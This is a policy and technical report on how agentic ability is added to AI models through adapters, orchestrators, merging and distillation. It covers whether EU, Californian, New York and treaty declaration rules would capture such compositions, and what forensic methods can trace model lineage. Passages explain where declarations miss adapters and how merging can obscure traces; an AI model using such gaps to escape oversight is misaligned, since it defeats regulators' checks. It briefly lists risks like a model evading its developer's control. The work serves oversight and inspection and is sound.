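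Adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations can also steer it, without a second model. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) tested this on Mistral-Small-3.2-24B in simulated retail conversations. Where the model would otherwise have written ordinary text, the addition made it start a tool call 92% of the time. Removing the same component stopped 75% of the calls it would have made. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This method controls when the model calls a tool, but the model had already learned how to use tools, and starting a call is only a small part of completing a task.

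### Small models that call larger ones

An orchestrator is a side model that decides what to do next and hands parts of the work to other models. In *ToolOrchestra*, a project led by Nvidia, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B for this role. In each of up to 50 turns, the orchestrator reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result. Its tools include web search, a program for running code, specialist models for mathematics and coding, and general models such as OpenAI's GPT-5. It chooses among them by reading a short description of each.

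The reward is zero if the attempt fails. Otherwise it is a weighted sum that reflects cost, speed and the user's preferences among the tools. Two successful Lisbon bookings would therefore earn different rewards if one called GPT-5 at every step and the other called it once to compare flights. The team trained the orchestrator partly on a public set of reasoning questions and partly on simulated tasks in ten domains, for which a language model wrote the databases, tools and correct actions. They varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator would not depend on one set. Training used 16 H100 chips, which would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

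Su and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains very hard academic questions, FRAMES tests factual research, and τ²-Bench tests the use of software functions in conversations with users.

| Model in charge | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Average cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Basic | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
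| Trained orchestrator | Basic and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 on all three tests at less than a third of the cost. But 80% to 85% of its improvement over Qwen3-8B with basic tools came from access to the other models, before it was trained as an orchestrator. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two-thirds, mainly by teaching the model when a cheaper tool would be good enough. GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models, because it gave too much work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

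The scores also depended on which models the orchestrator could call. With models it had not used in training, it scored 22.0 on HLE, 73.8 on FRAMES and 48.8 on τ²-Bench. Su and colleagues describe this as robust generalization, and the orchestrator beat every other model given the same tools. Training also made a bigger difference with these models than with the familiar ones. On FRAMES, the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 34.9. But the orchestrator's τ²-Bench score was 31 points lower than with the familiar models, which shows that it could not supply all the necessary skill alone.

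Later systems divide the work differently. In *COLLATOR* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model writes an executable plan that assigns tasks to standard Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 or 32 billion weights. Its reinforcement learning took 1,500 steps and used at most 480 examples from each dataset. *Maestro* (2026) trains an orchestrator to combine expert models with a library of skills. It succeeded on 70.1% of tasks in a single attempt and on 84.9% in at least one of 16 attempts. The paper attributes the difference to the orchestrator not reliably finding good combinations, though 16 attempts also allow more lucky successes.

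### What a test of the base model would show

An inspector who tested only the declared base model would get different results in each arrangement. With an adapter, the inspector would measure only the skill the base model already had, such as the 39.2% that the AppWorld agent's base model scored by itself. That score is enough to suggest an agent of sorts, but it greatly understates what the running system can do. A model that others steer by its scores would also show only its own ability. With an orchestrator, the result depends on which model the developer declared. GPT-5 is clearly an agent on its own, but a large model that only answers an orchestrator's questions could look like a tool even though the whole system pursues goals.

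The way the inspector runs the test also affects the result. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that tool-calling scores can change substantially with the system prompt, the random seed and how much of the earlier conversation the model is given, especially in tasks with several turns. Qin and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the document format for a base model. A low score for the base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks agentic skill, and even weaker evidence that a system combining it with other components does.

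The evidence is strongest for adapters because the AppWorld tests compare the same base model with and without the added skill on multi-step tasks. The orchestrator results show that a small trained model can run an effective agent, but several of the models it called were already capable agents. Researchers could test how much of the skill the small model can supply by pairing a trained orchestrator with a large model that had no agentic training and giving the pair tasks that last hours. For proxy tuning, even a test on short agent tasks would be informative.

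## Which compositions would a declaration of one training run record?

A declaration of one training run records a composition only if the composition is itself a training run. Distillation is a training run, so a developer could declare it, but merging is not. A declaration of the base model's pretraining would also leave out any adapter trained later.

The European Union and California already count later training runs toward a model's total computing power, and the EU's guidelines mention merging. Neither mentions adapters or specifically requires developers to report agentic reinforcement learning. Their thresholds are also far above the computing power used to train the agents in published experiments, so a company that adds agentic skill to someone else's model may have nothing to declare.

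### European rules

The most detailed definitions are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the act's rules for these models. It normally considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10^25 operations in total, the act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

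The Commission treats a model's large pretraining run and all later development by the same provider as one history, and the provider has to keep the model's technical documentation up to date throughout. The Commission chose this broad definition because techniques such as distillation and merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a provider trains an adapter and merges it into its own model, the result is still the same model, and its training documentation should cover both steps.

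A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to meet this test.

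A voluntary Code of Practice followed the same approach to documentation. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. In the code's Model Documentation Form, providers name any general-purpose models that they modified or fine-tuned to make their own. These would include the base model and probably any other complete models in a merge. But a small adapter would rarely count as a general-purpose model itself, so a provider could fill in the form correctly without listing it.

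### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Agentic reinforcement learning therefore counts toward the threshold, but the law doesn't require developers to report it separately. This gap matters because agentic skill makes some of the catastrophic risks the law is meant to address more likely. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists among these risks a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention and one that evades its developer's control.

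New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and in March 2026 signed amendments that bring it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The original version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The final version uses California's definition of a covered model (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Some extra duties now depend on a developer's revenue instead of its computing (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

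The New York law may not cover a company that only merges weights. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. A company that combines existing weights has arguably trained nothing. The state's Department of Financial Services could settle the question, because it has broad power to make rules under the act.

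In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a different approach, in which companies would report every quarter on their activities in the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) followed an executive order by President Biden that asked for information on "training, developing, or producing" certain large models. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

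| Rule | What it mainly covers | Threshold in operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | A model and its provider's later changes | 10^23, or 10^25 for systemic risk | In use, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A model, including later modifications | 10^26 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same models as in California | 10^26 | In force from January 2027 |
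| US Commerce Department proposal | A company's activities | 10^26 | Lapsed proposal |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A training run | 10^22 to declare | Proposal |

Of these, the draft treaty would reveal the most about how a model learned, because inspectors would see the training code and data. But its declarations describe training runs, so they would not by themselves show what someone later did with the resulting weights.

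### One adapter under four kinds of declaration

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, provide a real example of a composition that a declaration might miss. They used reinforcement learning to train five adapters for the same base model, including an agent adapter trained on 10,229 workplace-assistant tasks, then merged all five by task arithmetic with a scale of 0.6. On the function-calling test BFCL v3, the 4-billion-weight base model scored 63.9 on its own, 72.3 with the agent adapter and 68.6 after the merge. The corresponding scores for the 8-billion-weight model were 58.6, 63.5 and 63.8. The merge therefore kept just over half of the agent adapter's gain in the smaller model and all of it in the larger one.

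Suppose company A trains and declares the base model. Company B then trains only the agent adapter, merges it into the base model and offers the result as a service. The table shows what an inspector would learn if the law required a declaration for each run, each model, each developer or each deployed system.

| Unit of declaration | Base model's training | Adapter's agentic training | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
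| Training run | Recorded | Recorded separately, if the run is above the threshold | Not recorded |
| Model with its modifications | Recorded | Recorded, if B has a duty to report it | Recorded, if merging counts as a modification |
| Developer | Recorded by A | Recorded by B | Recorded by B, if the rule covers more than training |
| Deployed system | Recorded only if B must give the history of its components | Recorded only on the same condition | Merged model listed as a component |

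Even if both companies declared their training runs, the inspector would have two unconnected documents, one describing pretraining on text and the other an adapter trained on workplace tasks. Neither would show that B's service contains both the pretrained model and the adapter. The merge might not appear in the training logs either. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, for example, McClendon merged the AppWorld adapters in a different software environment from the one used to train them.

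It can also be unclear what counts as one run. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to repair code, use a terminal and do office tasks. They then continued training from the saved weights with more tasks and a fourth kind of work, building new software features. The model's average score on five agent benchmarks rose from 43.6 to 54.2 after the first stage and to 60.1 after the second. They explain that agent training often lasts weeks or months, during which new tasks become available. A declaration filed at the start would have listed 11,086 tasks and missed the 10,452 added later.

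Treating the **model with its modifications** as the unit suits merging best, because it connects the adapter to the base model. But under the EU's guidelines, the result depends on who made the change. If A had trained and merged the adapter itself, its documentation would have to cover the whole history. B would have to document its work only if it became the provider of the modified model, which the one-third test makes unlikely. If B fine-tuned the model through A's online service, A might still be responsible, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor.

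The Commission regards fine-tuning as one way of modifying a model, so training an adapter probably counts as a modification whether B merges the adapter or keeps it in a separate file.

**Developer.** A company's declaration could cover all its training and merging, including small runs that it would not have to declare separately. The Commerce Department's proposal was closest to this, although it applied only to companies with very large models or computing clusters. But such a declaration would not cover training done outside the company. Yuan and colleagues merged three agents that other groups had trained, so a complete declaration of their own activities could have contained no agentic reinforcement learning.

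Only a declaration of the **deployed system** would reliably cover a side model. The trained orchestrator in ToolOrchestra called GPT-5 and other models without changing their weights, so a declaration of any one of those models would miss the combination. A declaration of the system would list them all, along with any adapters the operator loads. An older California law already works at this level, though only for training data. It requires developers, according to CalMatters' digest of SB 53, to post documentation of the data behind a generative AI system or service when they release it to the public and after each substantial modification.

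A declaration of a system goes out of date whenever the operator replaces an adapter, and the operator may not know how a customer trained an adapter they uploaded. Publishing merged weights for download doesn't count as deploying a system, so system declarations would miss the merge until somebody used it in a service.

A rule for tools without agents would therefore need to combine two of these units. The operator would declare the system and list its components, and each component would have a record of the training and merges that produced it.

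### Agent training and the computing thresholds

Wang and colleagues trained their agent specialist in 2,271 GPU hours. They report only that all their runs used the same kind of GPU, without naming it, so counting the operations requires an assumption about its speed. At 10^15 operations per second, slightly above the peak speed that the Commission gives for an Nvidia H100, the run would come to

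2,271 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 8.2 × 10^21 operations.

The actual figure was probably lower, because chips rarely run at full speed. The Commission calculates compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H their peak speed and U the share of that speed in use. In its H100 example, H is 989 trillion operations per second and U is 50%, which would give 4.0 × 10^21 operations for this run. A newer chip could be faster, but it would have to average about 12,000 trillion operations per second for the run to reach 10^23.

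The table applies the higher speed of 10^15 to other published runs.

| Training | GPU hours | Operations | Share of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agent specialists (Wu, Yang and colleagues) | 700 and 997 | 2.5 × 10^21 and 3.6 × 10^21 | 3% and 4% |
| Agent specialist (Wang and colleagues) | 2,271 | 8.2 × 10^21 | 8% |
| Joint training on five domains (Wang and colleagues) | 10,051 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 36% |
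| 27-billion-weight agent (*Maco-RL*) | 12,572 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 45% |
| All five specialists (Wang and colleagues) | 15,779 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 57% |

None of these runs reaches 10^23 operations. At this speed, that would take about 28,000 GPU hours, while 10^25 would take 2.8 million and 10^26 would take 28 million. These are research runs on fairly small models, and a leading company could use far more compute to train an agent. But they show that agentic training can clearly change what a model can do and still fall below thresholds designed for pretraining.

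The draft treaty's threshold of 10^22 would require a declaration of the joint run but not of the agent specialist, although both trained on the same agent tasks and the merged model did about as well as the joint one. If inspectors added up the compute of all the runs that contributed to a merged model, joint training and merging would both be above the threshold.

#### Thresholds for the whole model

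The European and Californian thresholds apply to a model's total training, not to the agentic run alone. This helps when the same company does everything, because pretraining may already have put the model above the threshold. The Commission estimates the operations for many language models as 6PD, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A 4-billion-weight model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount in two of the Commission's examples, would need

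6 × (4 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations.

Such a model would already count as general-purpose in the EU. The agent specialist's run would add about 1% to the total. Since the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true value, an inspector couldn't tell from the total whether the run had taken place. The declaration would have to list the run separately.

The same run would also be far below the limit that applies when another company modifies the model. That limit is a third of the computing used for the original training, or 2.9 × 10^23 operations, about 35 times as much as the agent specialist needed. The Commission made the limit relative because the same amount of extra data takes more computing on a larger model. This is a sensible way to treat small and large models equally, but it assumes that the computing used for a modification shows how much it changes the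 model. The AppWorld agent by Chen and colleagues is a strong counterexample, because an adapter trained on at most 48,000 attempts nearly doubled the model's score.

Under the Commission's basic principle, a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's capabilities. The usual test, the one-third limit, is only an indication of such a change. The Commission could therefore decide that a small adapter that turns a tool into an agent is a significant change, but a company that relied on the usual test would have no reason to report it.

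#### Estimates for reinforcement learning

The Commission's two ways of estimating computing can give very different results for agentic training. *Maco-RL* reports 12,572 GPU hours and 1.85 billion tokens. The GPU hours give up to 4.5 × 10^22 operations, while the 6PD formula gives 3.0 × 10^20, which is 150 times less. The formula's estimate is too low because the token count leaves out prompts and the results of tool calls, which the model also processes. The GPU-hour estimate is too high because the chips spend time waiting and generate text well below their peak speed. The true number is between the two estimates, and the draft treaty's threshold of 10^22 operations also falls in that range.

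It also matters whether the computing used to generate attempts counts. In another run, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used 96 chips to generate attempts and 64 to update the weights. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts computing that contributes directly to weight updates. That could be read to include generating the attempts, since the updates depend on them. The guidelines are clearer about the systemic-risk threshold, for which providers must count the computing used to generate private training data, including data they discard.

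#### Merged and distilled models

Under the guidelines, a merged model's total must include the training of all the weights that went into it, but a distilled model's total need not include its teachers' training. Wang and colleagues made one of each from the same five specialists. On their nine tests, the distilled model averaged 61.57 and the TIES merge 61.00. Not counting the training of their common starting point, the merge's total would include all 15,779 GPU hours of specialist training, while the distilled model's would include only its own 1,452. An inspector who compared the totals would be misled about how much agentic training was behind each model.

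The guidelines also don't explain how to count training that the merged models share. Suppose a developer merges twelve versions of an 8-billion-weight model that was pretrained on 36 trillion tokens. Counting the pretraining once gives about 1.7 × 10^24 operations before fine-tuning, but counting it twelve times gives 2.1 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the merge above the systemic-risk threshold.

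### Wording that would cover composition

California's list of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications is a good starting point. A rule could extend it to composition with wording such as this:

> A developer must list every set of weights that went into a model or system and every training run that produced them, no matter who carried it out. Merging weights or attaching an adapter or side model counts as a modification, even if no training takes place.

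Under the first sentence, a model inherits the training history of any model it builds on. In the earlier example, B would have to list A's pretraining run as well as its own adapter. B wouldn't need to see A's confidential data, because it could refer to a declaration the inspector already has. EU law similarly lets companies that modify general-purpose models add information about their changes to the existing documentation.

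To be useful for a tool-only rule, the record would also have to describe the kind of training. For each run, the developer could state whether the model acted over several steps and received a reward for the outcome. The developer should separately state whether the training data included transcripts of agents, since these can also teach agentic skill. The record should name a distilled model's teacher models, even if their compute doesn't count toward the distilled model's total.

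The record also needs to identify the exact weights at each step, not just the model family. A record of the 4-billion-weight merge by Wu, Yang and colleagues could be quite short:

- **Base model:** Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with an identifier for the exact file.
- **Adapters:** mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and agent tasks, all trained by reinforcement learning.
- **Agentic training:** the agent adapter, on 10,229 workplace-assistant tasks.
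- **Merge:** task arithmetic with a scale of 0.6.
- **Training after the merge:** none.

Regulators could instead judge a base model by what others could easily turn it into. Biden's executive order did this by including models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous capabilities, and Aguirre's definition of autonomy is similar. Regulators would then not need to track every adapter. But under a tool-only rule, this test could cover nearly every capable base model, including those that people use only as tools. A record of what someone actually added would allow a more precise rule.

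Even good wording would leave some agentic skill undeclared. Some base models can act as agents after training on ordinary text, so there may be no agentic training run to list. The record's accuracy would also depend on the information developers enter, so inspectors would need ways to check it.

### The burden on people who publish small models

A rule that counts every merge as a modification would affect many researchers and hobbyists who publish adapters and merged models for free. They don't have compliance departments, and heavy penalties might lead them to stop publishing. The Commission gave some weight to this concern. It decided that not every modification should make someone a provider, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models.

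EU law also exempts many open-source models from providing technical documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect a model if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. That reasoning is much less convincing for a model's lineage, because a merged file doesn't come with a list of the models that went into it. The Commission acknowledges that an open-source release may reveal little about the data used to train or modify a model, and it still requires a public summary of that data.

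Recording a merge should take very little work, because anyone who performs one has to choose the models and settings first, and the software could save them in a standard format. Showing that a merge had not significantly improved agentic skill would take much more work. Publishers would need to run the model on something like AppWorld, as McClendon did, with a separate copy of the simulated apps for each task. Requiring only a short record would leave that testing to whoever wanted to use the model for something important.

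The harder problem is that publishers often don't know how others trained the models they downloaded. Someone who merged twelve public models, as Hitit and colleagues did, couldn't reasonably vouch for how each one was trained. The rule could let publishers answer "unknown" for training they did not carry out, as long as they identify the files they used. An inspector would then at least know which parts of the training history are missing.

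Companies that offer a system to the public could have a stricter duty to obtain the missing history of its components or choose components with a known history, much as manufacturers have to know where critical parts come from. This would put most of the work on organizations that have the resources for it and that inspectors can find. It would not cover a person who downloads a merged agent with an incomplete record and runs it privately.

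## Can an inspector establish how a model was assembled?

If a developer hands over the base model, the adapters and the merging rule, an inspector can repeat the merge in minutes and compare the result with the deployed weights. Without a full record, the inspector can often identify the base model and sometimes work out the proportions of a merge. Finding out how someone trained each component is harder. Researchers can now check the supervised training of an adapter step by step, if the trainer kept suitable records from the start. They have much less experience checking agentic reinforcement learning this way.

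These checks apply to stored files. An operator can also load adapters or call side models while the base model is running, so the inspector has to examine and test the running system too.

### Repeating a declared merge

If a company hands over the short record described earlier for the 4-billion-weight merge by Wu, Yang and colleagues, along with the base model and the five adapters, an inspector can repeat the merge. The inspector multiplies out each adapter, scales its change by 0.6, adds all five changes to the base weights and compares the result with the deployed file. The same calculation works for much larger models. *Memorization* (2025), a study of how language models memorize books, recomputed all 560 matrix changes that an adapter makes to a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

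An exact match requires the same files and the same procedure. Computers round after each addition, so adding the adapters in a different order can change the last digit of a weight. The record should give the order, the number format and the version of the merging software. For a random method such as DARE, it should also give the seed used to choose which entries to drop. If only the order is missing, the inspector can still check that every weight agrees to within rounding error, since four billion weights would not agree by chance.

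A mismatch can also help show what the record left out. If the record omitted the agent adapter, subtracting the inspector's result from the deployed weights would leave 0.6 times that adapter's change, plus rounding error. The inspector could add this remainder to the base model and test whether it improves performance on agent tasks.

A match proves which files the developer combined and how, but it doesn't show how the adapters were trained. An adapter trained by agentic reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate text are both pairs of matrices, so the sum will match even if the record describes the wrong training.

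### What an unexplained difference reveals

If the record is incomplete but the inspector knows the base model, the most useful clue is probably the rank of the difference between its weights and the deployed ones. A merged rank-16 adapter changes each matrix by a difference of rank at most 16. Full fine-tuning produces changes of much higher rank. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) found that the changes in two instruction-tuned models, gemma-2b-it and mistral-7b-it, had full or nearly full rank in every matrix except Gemma's token embeddings.

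Rounding blurs this pattern. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format whose values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. If an adapter raises a weight of 0.02 by 0.00003, the stored weight doesn't change, while an increase of 0.00008 becomes 0.00012. The difference the inspector sees is therefore the adapter's low-rank change plus a rounding error that usually has full rank. The inspector would have to look for a few strong directions above a weak background, which could be difficult if the adapter changed the weights very little.

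Merging can also hide the low-rank pattern that adapters leave in the weights. Adding five rank-16 adapters gives a change of rank up to 80, which is still low for a large matrix. But TIES keeps or discards individual entries of the multiplied-out matrices, so its result generally doesn't have low rank. A low-rank change is therefore good evidence of adapters, but an inspector can't rule them out just because the rank is high.

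Unchanged layers can also suggest that a model was trained with an adapter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, compares an adapter with full fine-tuning. The adapter left the embedding and output layers bit-for-bit identical to the base model's, while full fine-tuning changed both and moved the weights about seven times as far overall. This clue depends on how developers set up the adapter, because they can choose to adapt these layers too.

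None of this identifies the added skill. The share of changed weights doesn't help either, since it varied widely among the three agents that Yuan and colleagues merged.

### Finding the base model

An inspector who doesn't know the base model can look for it by comparing weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model resembles its ancestors much more than it resembles models trained separately. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so the test can use many reordered copies of one model and check whether the original resembles a second model more than the copies do. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from Mistral, was derived from Llama 2-70B.

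Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare models block by block. They multiply the matrices that carry information into and out of a block, M = W_out W_in, and subtract a component that all trained models of this kind tend to share:

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I.

Here, tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. The method then computes the cosine between the two models' R matrices for each pair of matching blocks and averages the results. The average is near 1 for related models and near 0 for unrelated ones.

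The method perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs among small language models of about 30 million weights, including models with merged adapters. In a case study of public models built like Llama 2, it correctly identified three descendants and seven unrelated models. Seven unrelated models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, because the paper's statistical guarantee with n such models is 1/(n + 1), or one in eight here.

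*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a more practical tool. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a public model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and compares them with a database of known base models. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. In its main test, the tool found the right parent for all 13 models, most of which had about 7 billion weights. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families.

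Reliable comparisons matter because lineage can be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

All of these tests miss distillation into a separately trained student model, because the student inherits none of its teacher's weights. Thakur and Khoury intentionally count such a student as unrelated. Deliberate changes to a model can also defeat some descent tests, so finding no relationship is weaker evidence than finding one.

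### Working out the recipe of a merge

The samples that modelDNA collects can also reveal the proportions of a merge. The tool looks for the combination of candidate task vectors that comes closest to the merged change:

τ_merged ≈ Σ α_i τ_i.

In the earlier example with four weights, agent A had the task vector (0.4, 0, 0.3, 0) and agent B had (0, 0.6, −0.1, 0). If the merged change is (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0), then 0.5 of each fits exactly, so the developer took a plain average. If the merged change is (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0), as untrimmed TIES produces, the best fit is 1.12 of A and 0.98 of B. This fit leaves errors of up to 0.06 because TIES doesn't treat all weights alike. With hundreds of thousands of sampled weights, such errors mostly cancel out in the estimated proportions.

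Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on Monarch-7B, a merge of three models made with DARE and TIES. Its creator had published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still classified the result as ambiguous, because the three-model mixture reduced the error by only 22% compared with the best single candidate, below the 30% required to classify a model as a merge. A lower threshold would risk mistaking ordinary fine-tuned models for merges.

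The inspector also has to supply the right candidate parents. When the tool had a model's grandparents but not its parent, it assigned 44% of the weights to one grandparent, which reflected the model's ancestry rather than how it was made. The tool's automatic scan flags a possible merge only if the parents come from different families. This is a serious limitation for agents, because specialists generally need to share a base model to merge successfully. To find an agent specialist in a merge, an inspector would already have to know about it and have its weights.

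Recovering a specialist from a merged model has the same requirement. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model*, train a small module to predict the correction β_t that turns the merged weights back into those of specialist t. Training minimizes

‖(θ_merged + β_t) − θ_t‖²,

so it uses the specialist's own weights θ_t as the target. The method works well for this purpose. Thirty image classifiers averaged 93.1% on their own tasks, a plain average of their weights scored 59.1%, and the recovered specialists scored 91.2%. On seven language tasks with the older model T5-large, recovery preserved 97.5% of the specialists' performance on average, but only 61% on one task.

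An inspector who tested only the stored merge would greatly underestimate the running system, which adds a correction for each input. The experiment is more useful to inspectors as a warning about this than as a way to discover unknown specialists.

### Which model came first?

Most similarity scores can show that two models are related but not which one came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family to work out the order. Suppose a developer fine-tunes one parent twice, and the two changes are nearly perpendicular and equal in length. The directions from the parent to its two children are then about 90 degrees apart, while the directions from one child to its parent and its sibling are only about 45 degrees apart. An inspector can therefore compare the angles at two models to judge which is the parent.

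An earlier method in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reconstructs whole family trees of models from the distances between their weights, but it requires information about whether each training stage made a model more general or more specialized.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, reconstruct models' lineage without seeing any weights. They give each model a fixed text and record the probability it assigns to each token. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and its descendants partly inherit this increase. If one model is the direct parent of another, the child should assign higher probability to examples of one additional task and about the same probability to the rest. If the supposed parent is actually a descendant, some probabilities should fall instead.

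The test used 25 trees, each with seven or nine models. The method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% with similar examples that the models had not trained on. Guessing would be right about one time in six on the smaller trees. A variant with a tuned threshold reached 84% with the training examples, but only 50% without them. On trees based on a model with 8 billion weights, the main method fell to 23% without the training examples. By contrast, a simple comparison of weight distances found every parent-child link, but not which model was the parent.

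The method also assumes that the inspector knows all the fine-tuning tasks and can see every model in the tree. It excludes merges, because a merged model has several parents.

| Test | Access needed | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury: shared ancestry | Both models' weights | About 30 million weights, plus a Llama 2 case study | Related and unrelated pairs fully separated |
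| Bin Adil and Aamir: base model | Samples of the weights and a list of candidates | 13 models, mostly about 7 billion weights | 13 of 13 parents found |
| Bin Adil and Aamir: merge recipe | Samples of the merged model and its components | Monarch-7B | Proportions within 0.011 |
| Ogawa and colleagues: family tree | Token probabilities and example texts | 25 trees, 3 to 8 billion weights per model | 74% of parents found, or 56% without training examples |
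| Jung and colleagues: recovery of specialists | Merged and specialist weights | Image models and T5-large, under 1 billion weights | Over 95% of average performance |

### Inferring what a model learned to do

Some researchers try to infer the content of training from the weight change. An adapter's two matrices are hard to compare directly with another's because many different pairs have the same product. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) convert all pairs with the same product into one standard form, then train a second network to predict the adapter's attributes and performance from it. They report strong results without running the base model or seeing the training data.

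Other evidence suggests that training data leaves a recognizable trace. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) found that adapters trained on the same data had very similar weight distributions, even when their base models differed. This similarity may help an inspector match an adapter to a known dataset, but not identify an unfamiliar dataset.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about what it learned. The researchers fine-tune many variants of one base model, train the adapter on questions and answers about what each variant learned, and then attach it to new variants. An inspector could try to build a similar tool for agentic skill by training variants of the declared base model with and without agentic reinforcement learning. No one seems to have shown that this works.

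*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a narrower test, which checks whether a developer used particular prompts in reinforcement learning. An inspector needs the released weights and a list of prompts to check. Prompts that the base model already handled well leave only a weak trace, because they barely changed the weights. An inspector who suspects that a developer used a known set of agent tasks could try this test, but it was designed for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

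For now, these methods can suggest which models to examine more closely, but they are not reliable enough to classify an adapter as agentic. Testing the adapter on agent tasks would give more direct evidence.

### Public lineage records

An inspector would have less to investigate if public records were complete. On Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, uploaders can name a model's base and say how they derived the new model, for example by fine-tuning or merging. These fields are optional, and Hugging Face doesn't verify them. Some people who publish merges, including Monarch-7B's creator, also post the complete settings.

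*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2.75 million model repositories on the site in March 2026. Only 25.8% had usable information about their base model. Popular models were better documented, but 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth still lacked this information. Original base models have no parent to name, but they made up only 0.4% of the models on the site in 2025, too few to explain the gap.

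An inspector can sometimes learn a model's base model from its written description. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) searched the descriptions of 2,055 derived models, nearly all of them fine-tuned, and found the correct base model among the names mentioned for 54.3%. This figure probably overstates how well a typical model is documented, because the benchmark includes only models whose base is known.

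Records of how people derived a model are also incomplete. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half lacked this information. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788, and many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to belong to longer chains. The predictions could help an inspector decide where to look, but they don't prove how a model was derived.

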